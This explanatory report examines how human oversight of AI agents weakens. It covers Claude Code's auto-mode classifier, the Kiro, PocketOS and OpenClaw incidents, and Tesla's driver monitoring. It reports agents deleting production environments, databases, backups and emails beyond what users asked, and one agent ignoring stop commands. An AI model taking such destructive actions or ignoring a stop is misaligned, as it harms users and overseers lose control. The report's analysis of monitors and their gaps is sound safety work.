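# Erosion of human control and expansion of decision scope in deployed AI systems

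## Claude's permission prompts and their replacement by an automated check

Claude Code is a programming tool from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the model carries it out in steps by reading files, editing them, running commands and fetching material from the network. Software that uses tools in this way is called an AI agent. Most of its steps are harmless, but a few can do damage, because the command line that runs a test suite can also wipe a database. Anthropic's first safeguard was the permission prompt, a request for the developer's approval before a step ran. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), every file change and shell command produced this prompt under the original default. This kept a human in the loop, meaning that no such change or command took effect until a person approved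 it.

During 2026 Anthropic handed approval to a second model, in a feature called auto mode. It was released as a preview for the Team plan on 24 March and reached all users on 10 July. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported on 14 August that the change had taken effect. Enterprise customers kept the old default a few weeks longer. According to the developer timwei (2026), in *Claude code 新手篇 8.5： Auto mode*, an update on 25 September extended the new default to every plan. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team users.

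Anthropic chose each of these steps, and users can reverse them for themselves. A keystroke restores permission prompts in a running session, a setting makes that permanent, and an administrator can remove auto mode for a whole organisation. Developers who had already set a different default kept it, though some got a one-time invitation to switch.

### How the check works

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the fixed order of tests that auto mode applies to each action. The developer's own rules come first. A rule can always allow a certain command, always refuse it or always ask the developer. Auto mode keeps most of these rules but suspends the broadest permissions, such as one that allows any Python script, because a script can contain anything and would run unchecked. Next, the agent may read files and edit those inside the project folder without further review, apart from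 a few protected locations. Version-control software keeps earlier versions of a project, so a developer can find and undo a bad edit afterwards. Shell commands, network requests and most work outside the project folder go to the classifier, a separate model that decides whether each action may run.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains how the classifier works. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary, so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the result, and the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. A quick first pass gives a yes or a no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags get a slower second pass with written reasoning. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the first pass alone blocked 8.5%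 of the harmless ones, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%.

The classifier has to check whether the user authorized an action as well as whether it is dangerous. Deleting a branch, a parallel line of work in a code repository, is fine if the developer asked for exactly that. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and the agent issued a command to delete every branch on the shared server that matched a pattern. Auto mode should block such an action, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

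When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another route, usually without involving the developer. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, pause auto mode and bring back the permission prompts, so the developer remains a last resort. But work no longer stops before each risky step for someone to review it. The developer is now "on the loop", meaning that the agent acts by itself while the developer watches and can step in. Watching may be enough to stop a long series of bad edits, but a deletion can finish in under a second, leaving almost no time between the first sign of harm and the moment the action can no longer be stopped. For actions like that, the classifier is in practice the only check.

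Anthropic has also both loosened and tightened the rules in successive software versions. Before version 2.1.203, the classifier blocked any direct push to a repository's main branch, the copy on which colleagues build. Since version 2.1.211, it has allowed these pushes by default and examined only what they contain. Over the same months, Anthropic added many new blocks, including on merging a change that no human has approved and on switching off automated tests. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run, in which there is no person to ask, once it reached the limit on repeated blocks. By September, it still blocked the action but let the run continue. These updates change the system's decision scope, the range and weight of the decisions it settles, and a developer can easily install them without reading the release notes.

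### What users had done to the prompts

Many users had already stopped approving Claude's actions one by one before Anthropic replaced permission prompts with an automated check. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's February study of millions of interactions, found that among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approve, meaning that no action waited for a person. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions (a turn is one stretch of work between Claude's starting and stopping).

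Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since people supervise trusted colleagues in a similar way. However, the interruption figures are weaker evidence of safety oversight than they first appear. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Less common reasons were that users had enough help to proceed alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. People were mostly steering the work, and few of these reasons have much to do with preventing damage. The rate is also measured per turn, and a turn that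 never pauses for approval can contain many more actions than one that does, so interrupting 9% of turns need not mean paying closer attention to each action. Anthropic also cautions that, because the product started everyone on manual approval, part of the rise in auto-approve may just reflect people setting it up the way they wanted.

The same study introduced the phrase "deployment overhang" for a gap between the autonomy that models could handle and the autonomy that people give them. Several findings supported this idea. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. This growth was smooth across model releases, whereas one would expect jumps if each new model had caused it. Inside Anthropic, from August to December, success on the hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per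 session. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

Anthropic warns that METR's figure and its own are not directly comparable, since METR's measures how long a human would need and Anthropic's measures how long the model ran. The word "overhang" is also a problem because it suggests unused capacity. At a 50% success rate, half of the attempts fail, and some of the gap may come from people checking work that needs it. Meanwhile, the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

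Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts when Anthropic wrote its engineering post in March, and 97% according to the August announcement. Anthropic reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. About 5% had allowed every command, and another 43% had allowed a whole programming language, which in practice also allows any command. The share with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, in a mode that Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines. Anthropic elsewhere puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, so even a modest rate of prompts means many clicks.

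After enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. It is related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but much of it comes from repetition. A person who doesn't particularly trust the agent may still approve the fortieth prompt because the previous 39 were fine.

### The study of 1,053 testers

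A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most prompts are for routine commands that an attentive reviewer would approve too. Anthropic commissioned an experiment to measure how often people approve commands they should refuse.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what it presented as a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without ever running the dangerous command. Anthropic then tested the auto mode classifier on the same commands.

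The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier let through. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
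| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row shows that the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, about 5%. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught around 16. They did worse on these commands than on the rest, presumably because commands that the classifier misses also tend to look harmless to people. Adding every tester's refusals to the classifier's would have raised the total caught from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%).

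Testers were also less likely to refuse the dangerous command later in a session. Those who met it early refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who met it after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester faced only one such command, so these figures compare different people rather than following the same people as they tired, but the decline is what approval fatigue would produce. Fatigue can account for only part of the failure, since even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

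These numbers make a good case that auto mode strengthens safety. People approve plainly dangerous commands 86% of the time, so the prompts give little protection while letting everyone believe that a human is checking. The low rate of false alarms in March shows that the classifier does not score well simply by blocking nearly everything. For the quarter of sessions that started with no checks, any working classifier is an improvement. Anthropic had already concluded in February that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene.

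### How far the evidence reaches

Anthropic designed and published the comparison with human reviewers, and it had a commercial interest in the outcome. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, users complete about 25% more code submissions, and *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The figures could still be right, and a gap of 800 against 6 is too large for small flaws in the design to explain, but Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason for someone outside the company to repeat the experiment.

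The choice of testers matters more, because they were not working on their own code, would not have to repair any damage, and had reason to assume that a test environment contained nothing worth protecting. A developer with access to a live customer database has more reason to read the prompts. The testers' expertise is also unclear, since Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The experiment probably understates how well a careful project owner would do, though nobody knows by how much. The 97% approval rate among real users gives little reason to think that most owners are careful.

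The two tests also covered different kinds of danger. The vendor used commands that were obviously dangerous, while Anthropic's March evaluation used 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of these, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the risk correctly but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked Claude to tidy up a proposed change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Users can judge whether they agreed to an action better than any classifier can, because they know what they meant. The testers had no such advantage with a command that someone had slipped into a stranger's project. The 6 out of 116 result is therefore weak evidence of how well people would catch actions that are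 dangerous only because nobody asked for them. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which describes itself as the first independent evaluation of auto mode, reports a miss rate well above Anthropic's 17% on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because file edits skip the classifier.

Anthropic supports the experiment's result with data from real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 for severity of harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions for review, and the accounts had agreed to such use of their data. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure for flagged sessions in auto mode was 2.4%, and auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

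This is useful because it covers actual harm in sessions with real users. But the percentages describe only flagged sessions, so estimating the risk of an ordinary session also requires knowing how often sessions in each mode are flagged. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions, reversing the order. This reversal happens when the flagging rate in auto mode is more than 2.6 times the manual rate. The true ratio could be higher or lower. Auto mode sessions may run longer and contain more to flag, but they may also contain less because the classifier has already stopped some of it.

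Users also chose their own mode in those months, so the two groups may have differed in skill and in the work they were doing. About half of command-line users have rules that approve some commands automatically, so some of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions may never have produced a prompt.

The strongest argument for auto mode concerns people who had switched the checks off. Yet developers who had set bypassing as their personal default kept it unless they accepted the invitation to change, and the command that starts a session without checks still overrides the default. The August change automatically moved only people who had never chosen a mode, including newcomers, the group most likely to be approving actions one at a time. In March, Anthropic had written that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and that it was meant for people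 who skip permissions and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the trouble. Five months later it was the default for everyone on three plans. New evidence from the intervening months suggests that careful reviewers are rare, but the earlier judgement still applies to them.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools and has long warned about the security of coding agents, agreed the day after the announcement with the main argument that asking people to click OK every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through, and he wanted more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm, which works even when the reviewer, human or machine, makes a mistake.

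### Why people reject plans and approve commands

In the August data, users reject 39% of the task plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This is one sign that the same users do exercise judgement.

Some of that difference arises because rejecting a plan means something different from refusing a command. A user who dislikes a plan picks "No, keep planning" and tells Claude what to change, so many of the 39% must be ordinary revisions with no bearing on safety. Refusing a command holds up a job that the user wants finished. Users also have less reason to refuse commands, since most are safe, while many first plans could be improved.

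Even so, a plan is easier to judge than a shell command. It arrives once, at a natural pause, and describes in words what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. A shell command arrives in the middle of the work, perhaps the sixtieth that day, and the user has to work out its effects on a system they may not fully see. Anthropic's figures do not separate these explanations. An experiment that slipped a dangerous step into a plan, as the vendor did with a prompt, would show how much of the 39% is real scrutiny.

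If legibility and timing matter, human attention is better spent on a few large questions than on hundreds of small ones. But plan approval cannot replace a check on individual actions, because much of the trouble comes from steps improvised during the work. Anthropic describes one of its own sessions in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier denied the action, and the user decided what to do next. No plan would have listed that step, since it became relevant only after the upload failed.

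Auto mode also discourages clarifying questions. Anthropic's documentation now says that it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for them, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions depend on it. In February the company had found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It called such stops an important kind of oversight and urged other developers to train for them. A classifier that blocks dangerous actions does not make up for fewer questions, because an agent can misunderstand a task and spend an hour building the wrong thing without doing anything dangerous.

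### From code to other work

The October extension took auto mode beyond the setting where Anthropic had tested it. Anthropic noted in the announcement that the data are "specifically for Claude Code". The company said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products. That may well be true, but the published comparison with human reviewers concerns shell commands.

Reducing review is relatively safe in programming because code can be run to see whether it works, earlier versions are saved, and colleagues often read a change before it goes live. Anthropic made the same point in February and added that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take considerable effort, which could slow the growth of trust. In its sample of agent actions from outside customers, nearly half were software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The study's example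 of an irreversible action was an email to a customer.

The Claude apps do more of that kind of work. Anthropic's *Release notes* show that by late November, test versions of new features let Claude operate desktop programs that a user had given it access to and send files to connected apps. In September, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announced the merger of its chat app with its agent for general work and promised users that "You keep the final say". Under auto mode, a user can still stop the work or reject the result, but that comes too late for a message Claude has already sent.

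Some of Anthropic's own showcase customers had already limited their use of auto mode. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, Kai Zhou, who uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual review when Claude comments on a colleague's code in his name. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, Evan Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Chad Kunsman, at the payroll and software company Gusto, verifies each step himself when a session touches live infrastructure, as Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes. All three restored human review only where a mistake would affect other people or could not be undone, and they had to identify those cases and change the settings themselves.

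## Amazon's Kiro outage and agents that inherit human authority

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, normally required a second person to approve changes to production systems, which are the systems customers use. In mid-December 2025, an AWS engineer gave Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, a bug to fix. Kiro worked with the engineer's elevated access, and the second approval did not apply. It chose to delete and rebuild the environment that ran AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on the cloud. Cost Explorer was down for about 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

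Four people familiar with the outage described it to the Financial Times, which published its report in February 2026. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report. Amazon disputes the newspaper's explanation of the cause.

### User error or agent error

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that a misconfigured role, the set of permissions under which someone works, could cause the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. It stressed that the disruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and called this an access control problem rather than an AI autonomy problem.

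According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Both accounts describe access that was too broad, but they differ on whether the agent helps explain the outage. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, and it said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. But the role explains only why the deletion was possible. In the press account, Kiro chose deletion as the way to fix a bug, and Amazon's rebuttal does not discuss that choice. Two-person review is meant to catch such choices, and a second engineer who read the plan might well have asked for a less destructive fix.

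AWS also said that Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default, but did not say whether the engineer had kept that default. If so, the engineer approved the deletion, much as users approve nearly all permission prompts; if not, nobody reviewed it. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, never published it.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this one affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

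### What Amazon tightened afterwards

After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and added staff training. This restored some human control, but it is hard to tell how much. The Stack noted that AWS had not specified who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The wording also leaves unclear whether a colleague reviews only the request for access or every change that follows. Only a review of each change would have required a second person to check Kiro's deletion before it happened.

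A separate dispute concerns Amazon's retail site, which had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that this reference disappeared before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

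Yet NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" on 335 critical retail systems, under which engineers must get two reviews before deploying a change. The denial and the reset are compatible if the rule applied to every engineer, whether or not they used AI. Such a rule is arguably better than one limited to AI-assisted changes, because nobody has to work out which changes came from an agent.

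Meanwhile Amazon kept extending what Kiro can do alone. In August it released Kiro Crew. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as a system that lets Kiro agents investigate incidents, sort tickets and carry out migrations without active supervision.

### How authority passes from a person to an agent

A cloud platform checks each request against the permissions attached to the credential used to make it, and does not normally distinguish between a person and a program using that credential. Organisations tend to grant engineers broad permissions because they may need wide access in an emergency. Engineers normally use little of this access, and training, caution and the prospect of explaining a mistake to colleagues discourage them from using the rest carelessly. An agent running under the same credential gets all of the access without those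 restraints.

The original permission therefore depended on the unwritten conditions that a particular person would use it for their own job and with their own judgement. An agent that takes over the work inherits the permission even though those conditions no longer hold, so its decision scope grows without anyone deciding that it should.

Approval rules can fail in the same way. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that Kiro inherited the engineer's place in the approval process as well as the permissions. The rule was meant to involve two people, but one was enough to satisfy it, and that person was no longer making the decision. They write that Kiro bypassed the sign-off, whereas the Financial Times reported that the engineers did not need sign-off. In both accounts, no second person looked at the change.

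An AI system can also keep access to data after the conditions that allowed it have ended, even when that access isn't transferred. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, kept returning cached material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them.

### The record of 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues studied what forms such failures take and how these change when agents do more on their own. They searched two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505), as they stood on 17 June 2026. They looked for 98 agent products by name, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". This gave 979 records, or 950 after removing duplicates. They then checked the linked news reports and dropped another 255 records: 135 did not concern an agent in real use, 52 involved no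 actual failure, and in 68 the harm did not arise between the agent and the people dealing with it.

Two researchers then described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups with their colleagues over more than sixteen rounds. This produced 12 failure modes, and one incident can show several. They coded autonomy as low if the user was involved each time the agent contributed, and as high if the agent led while the user delegated, approved or watched. Both researchers separately coded 139 incidents. Their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy.

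| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance of information | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility of the agent's actions | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation (doing more than the user asked) | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 |
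| | No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| | Failed attempt to stop or hand over | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Behavioural drift | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| | Emotional or cognitive dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |

These counts cover reported incidents and don't measure how often agents fail. The collections probably over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in the English-language press, and they rarely include failures that a company catches internally. The Kiro outage might not have been recorded if four people had not talked to a newspaper. The researchers also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, all of which fit the existing failure modes. That suggests roughly 230 eligible cases are missing overall.

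High-autonomy incidents make up 35% of the corpus but 54 of the 60 incidents in which nobody could intervene in time. The definitions partly explain this, since the user of an agent that leads the task is by definition not present at every step. Other differences between old and new products may also contribute, because the records run from 2016 to 2026 and the more autonomous systems come mostly from the later years. High-autonomy incidents also account for 28 of the 44 cases of overextended authority. Their share of failed attempts to stop or hand over is 40%, close to their share of the corpus, as people also struggled to make ordinary chatbots change course.

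### Nine seconds, and a stop command that failed

One of the 60 incidents without timely intervention happened to the company PocketOS. A coding agent made with Cursor was doing routine work on a test system when it used an access token from the hosting provider Railway to delete PocketOS's production database and every volume-level backup. The token was meant for managing internet domains, but it also carried authority to delete production data. The deletion took about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in, so human oversight could only have worked before it began.

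In another case, a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw begin mass-deleting emails from her Gmail inbox. She noticed while most of the harm could presumably still be prevented, and she repeatedly told the agent to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone", she said. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

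She was an attentive human on the loop, but her means of stepping in did not work. Wang and colleagues observe that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. A dependable stop control has to act on the running program from outside, and the person watching needs it within reach.

### Permissions that expire

If old permissions are the problem, one remedy is to make them expire. In December 2026 AWS previewed a service that gives each agent its own short-lived credentials. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) reports that one type lasts at most an hour, while another lasts 12 hours unless an administrator shortens it. A feature from November covers agents that operate desktop programs for an employee. *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입* (최, 2026) reports that such an agent works with the employee's permissions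 and gets temporary credentials for each session, and that the log identifies both the agent and the employee.

Expiry works well against stolen or forgotten credentials. It would probably not have prevented the Kiro outage, because Kiro was working on the task it had just received. An hour is plenty of time to delete an environment, and the PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds for its deletion.

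The separate identity may be more useful than the time limit, because a platform that can tell an agent from an engineer can require a second approval for the agent's actions. Agents and engineers are harder to tell apart on an engineer's own laptop. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows how a company can do it by passing session identifiers into AWS's activity log. Coding agents such as Claude Code already make these identifiers available to the tools they launch. The method relies on agents not hiding what they are, which Steele thinks is generally a safe assumption.

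Giving an agent its own identity does not by itself reduce what it can do. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) warns that an agent under a broad role inherits that role's access, and quotes AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". Kiro would have met that standard in December 2025 because it had the same access as the engineer, but the engineer's access was itself too broad.

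### A fixed ceiling and renewed authorization

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a limit that belongs to the grant rather than to the person. When a user authorizes an agent, the grant fixes a ceiling *B*, the full set of effects that the agent may ever cause under it. The authority that is active at time *t* is whatever the system proposes at that moment, cut down to the part that lies inside the ceiling:

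$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

Active authority can shrink at any time. It can grow back towards the ceiling if the agent meets set conditions, such as passing tests, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. This is because an agent often produces the evidence of its own good performance, and would otherwise help to widen its own authority.

Zhang and Zhang prove that no protected effect can then fall outside what users have authorized. The effects of an action lie within those that a monitor has verified, which lie within the active authority, which lies within the ceiling. The proof assumes that every relevant action passes through the monitor, that the monitor never underestimates an action's effects, and that the agent cannot tamper with the monitor. The first assumption is hard to meet in practice, because an agent that can call a hosting provider directly with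 a powerful token, as at PocketOS, may bypass the monitor.

The proof also does not show that a permitted action is what the user wanted. A permission ceiling set at the engineer's full access would have allowed Kiro to delete the environment. Someone has to decide before the work starts that fixing a bug does not include deleting a live environment.

AWS began promoting fixed limits for agents in December 2026, when it previewed Greenlight. Companies write rules for their agents, and the service uses mathematical logic to verify that the agents will stay within them (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). KBY Technologies cautions that a strictly enforced rule can still be wrong. However, a general ban on deleting production resources is easy to write and would cover many cases that nobody had thought of individually.

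Each grant in Zhang and Zhang's scheme also lists the changes under which it remains valid. After any other change, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is small. The change might be a different model, a new tool or credential, or a subagent that takes over part of the work. It might also be a new phase of the task, such as moving from testing a fix to deploying it, even if the agent itself stays the same. In the Kiro case, this rule could have suspended the permission to investigate a bug at the point where the repair became the deletion of a live environment.

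It is hard to decide how sensitive the list should be. A strict list would halt work after every software update and bring back the stream of approvals that people stop reading, while a loose one would miss changes like the Claude Code update that started allowing direct pushes to a main branch. Zhang and Zhang do not ask for a new approval after every update, so whoever writes the grant has to predict which changes will matter.

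### Actions that can be undone

Reversibility requires less foresight because it can limit the damage from a mistake nobody predicted, but people have to arrange it in advance. Wang and colleagues stress that an action can be undone only if it leaves intact whatever is needed to undo it. At PocketOS, the agent could use the same token to delete both the database and its backups. While clearing a single project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Backups under a separate credential, or a delay before deletions become final, would protect against much of this damage whether or not anyone was watching.

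Amazon's Kiro team applies a version of the idea in its own operations. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alarms and lets an engineer decide what to do next. The agent only reads information in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can put the rest behind a check. A person could plausibly review each of these carefully, since they make up only about three calls in a hundred. An agent that repairs systems would need more of its calls reviewed, because it has to change those systems.

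Information that leaves a company is also hard to take back. In one of the 695 incidents, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request that looked like routine administration. In another, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place. Even when recovery is possible, it takes time. Kiro planned to recreate what it deleted, but customers in the region still went without the service for 13 hours.

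## Tesla's driver monitoring across software updates

Tesla sells two systems that steer, accelerate and brake while a person supervises. Autopilot, introduced in 2015, combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which holds the lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets and can follow a whole route. Both are Level 2 systems on the industry's scale of driving automation, so the driver has to watch the road all the time, notice what the system misses and take over at once. The driver is on the loop, like a developer watching a coding agent, but often has only a few seconds to step in.

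The system depends on an attentive driver, so the car has to check that the driver is paying attention. Tesla first did this with a sensor that detects the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects none for a set time, the car warns the driver. This method can't detect where the driver is looking, and Krisher notes in *Tesla is allowing no-hands driving with Autopilot for longer periods*, an Associated Press report from August 2023, that Consumer Reports found it easy to bypass. A camera facing the driver can follow their gaze and recognise a phone. Most other carmakers already used infrared cameras for this purpose. Tesla added cabin cameras to newer cars, but when Consumer Reports tested them in 2022, they monitored drivers only in FSD, not in Autopilot.

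### The Williston crash

In 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a tractor-trailer crossing its path in Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot regulate carmakers, found that the driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip. The car sensed his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

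These figures show how little contact with the wheel Autopilot required. At its original warning interval of about three minutes, a dozen two-second touches would have been enough to avoid warnings for 37 minutes. The figures do not show how long he looked away, because the sensor can miss hands that rest lightly on the wheel.

People who begin to use automation tend to trust it too much and stop paying attention, as AgriNews (2023) notes in its account of the crash. This automation bias grows out of ordinary experience. If a system makes one dangerous mistake every 20,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year will probably see none in the first year, and each trip without a mistake is a reason to relax a little more. A better system makes this problem worse in one respect, because the driver goes longer without a reminder that it can fail.

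The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed its own investigation without seeking a recall, though it criticized how Tesla marketed Autopilot. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to divided highways with controlled access and monitor drivers better. The other five responded, but according to the NTSB, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, did not reply even after the board's chair wrote to him in 2021.

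### Changes to monitoring since 2015

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Autopilot warns after about three minutes without force on the wheel | Starting point |
| Before August 2023 | Interval falls to about 30 seconds, then varies between updates | Tighter at first |
| By July 2023 | Some cars go much longer without asking for hands on the wheel | Looser |
| December 2023 | Recall adds stricter checks, larger alerts and one-week suspensions | Tighter |
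| By May 2024 | Tesla alters the sensitivity of one of the recall's checks | Not stated |
| 2024 | FSD's alert for degraded performance turns from red to yellow and loses its chime | Looser |
| 2025 | FSD version 13.2.9 tolerates brief glances away from the road | Looser |
| August–September 2025 | NHTSA questions a function offering FSD to drowsy drivers | Looser |
| December 2025 | Musk says drivers may text, depending on traffic | Looser, in a statement only |
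| May 2026 | Version 14.3.3 gives fewer alerts when drivers look away | Looser |
| July 2026 | App code points to a camera check of the driver's identity | Possibly tighter |
| September 2026 | Version 14.3.9 can switch FSD on when a driver seems inattentive | Mixed |

The recall followed more than two years of investigation by NHTSA, whereas Tesla made the looser changes on its own initiative. Musk explained why on an April 2025 earnings call, quoted in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*. The requirement to pay attention "reduces the value somewhat", he said, and Tesla would relax it a little "every few weeks or every month". He also said that drivers were switching FSD off to change a song or adjust the navigation without getting a warning, then switching it back on, which he considered less safe than leaving it on.

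That argument is partly right, since a driver looking at a touchscreen is probably better off with assistance than without it. But it only justifies tolerating a short glance at the screen, while Musk's stated aim was a car in which people could do whatever they wanted, including sleep. The release notes for version 13.2.9 did not mention the change. Owners noticed it while driving, and Tesla's head of Autopilot software then confirmed it.

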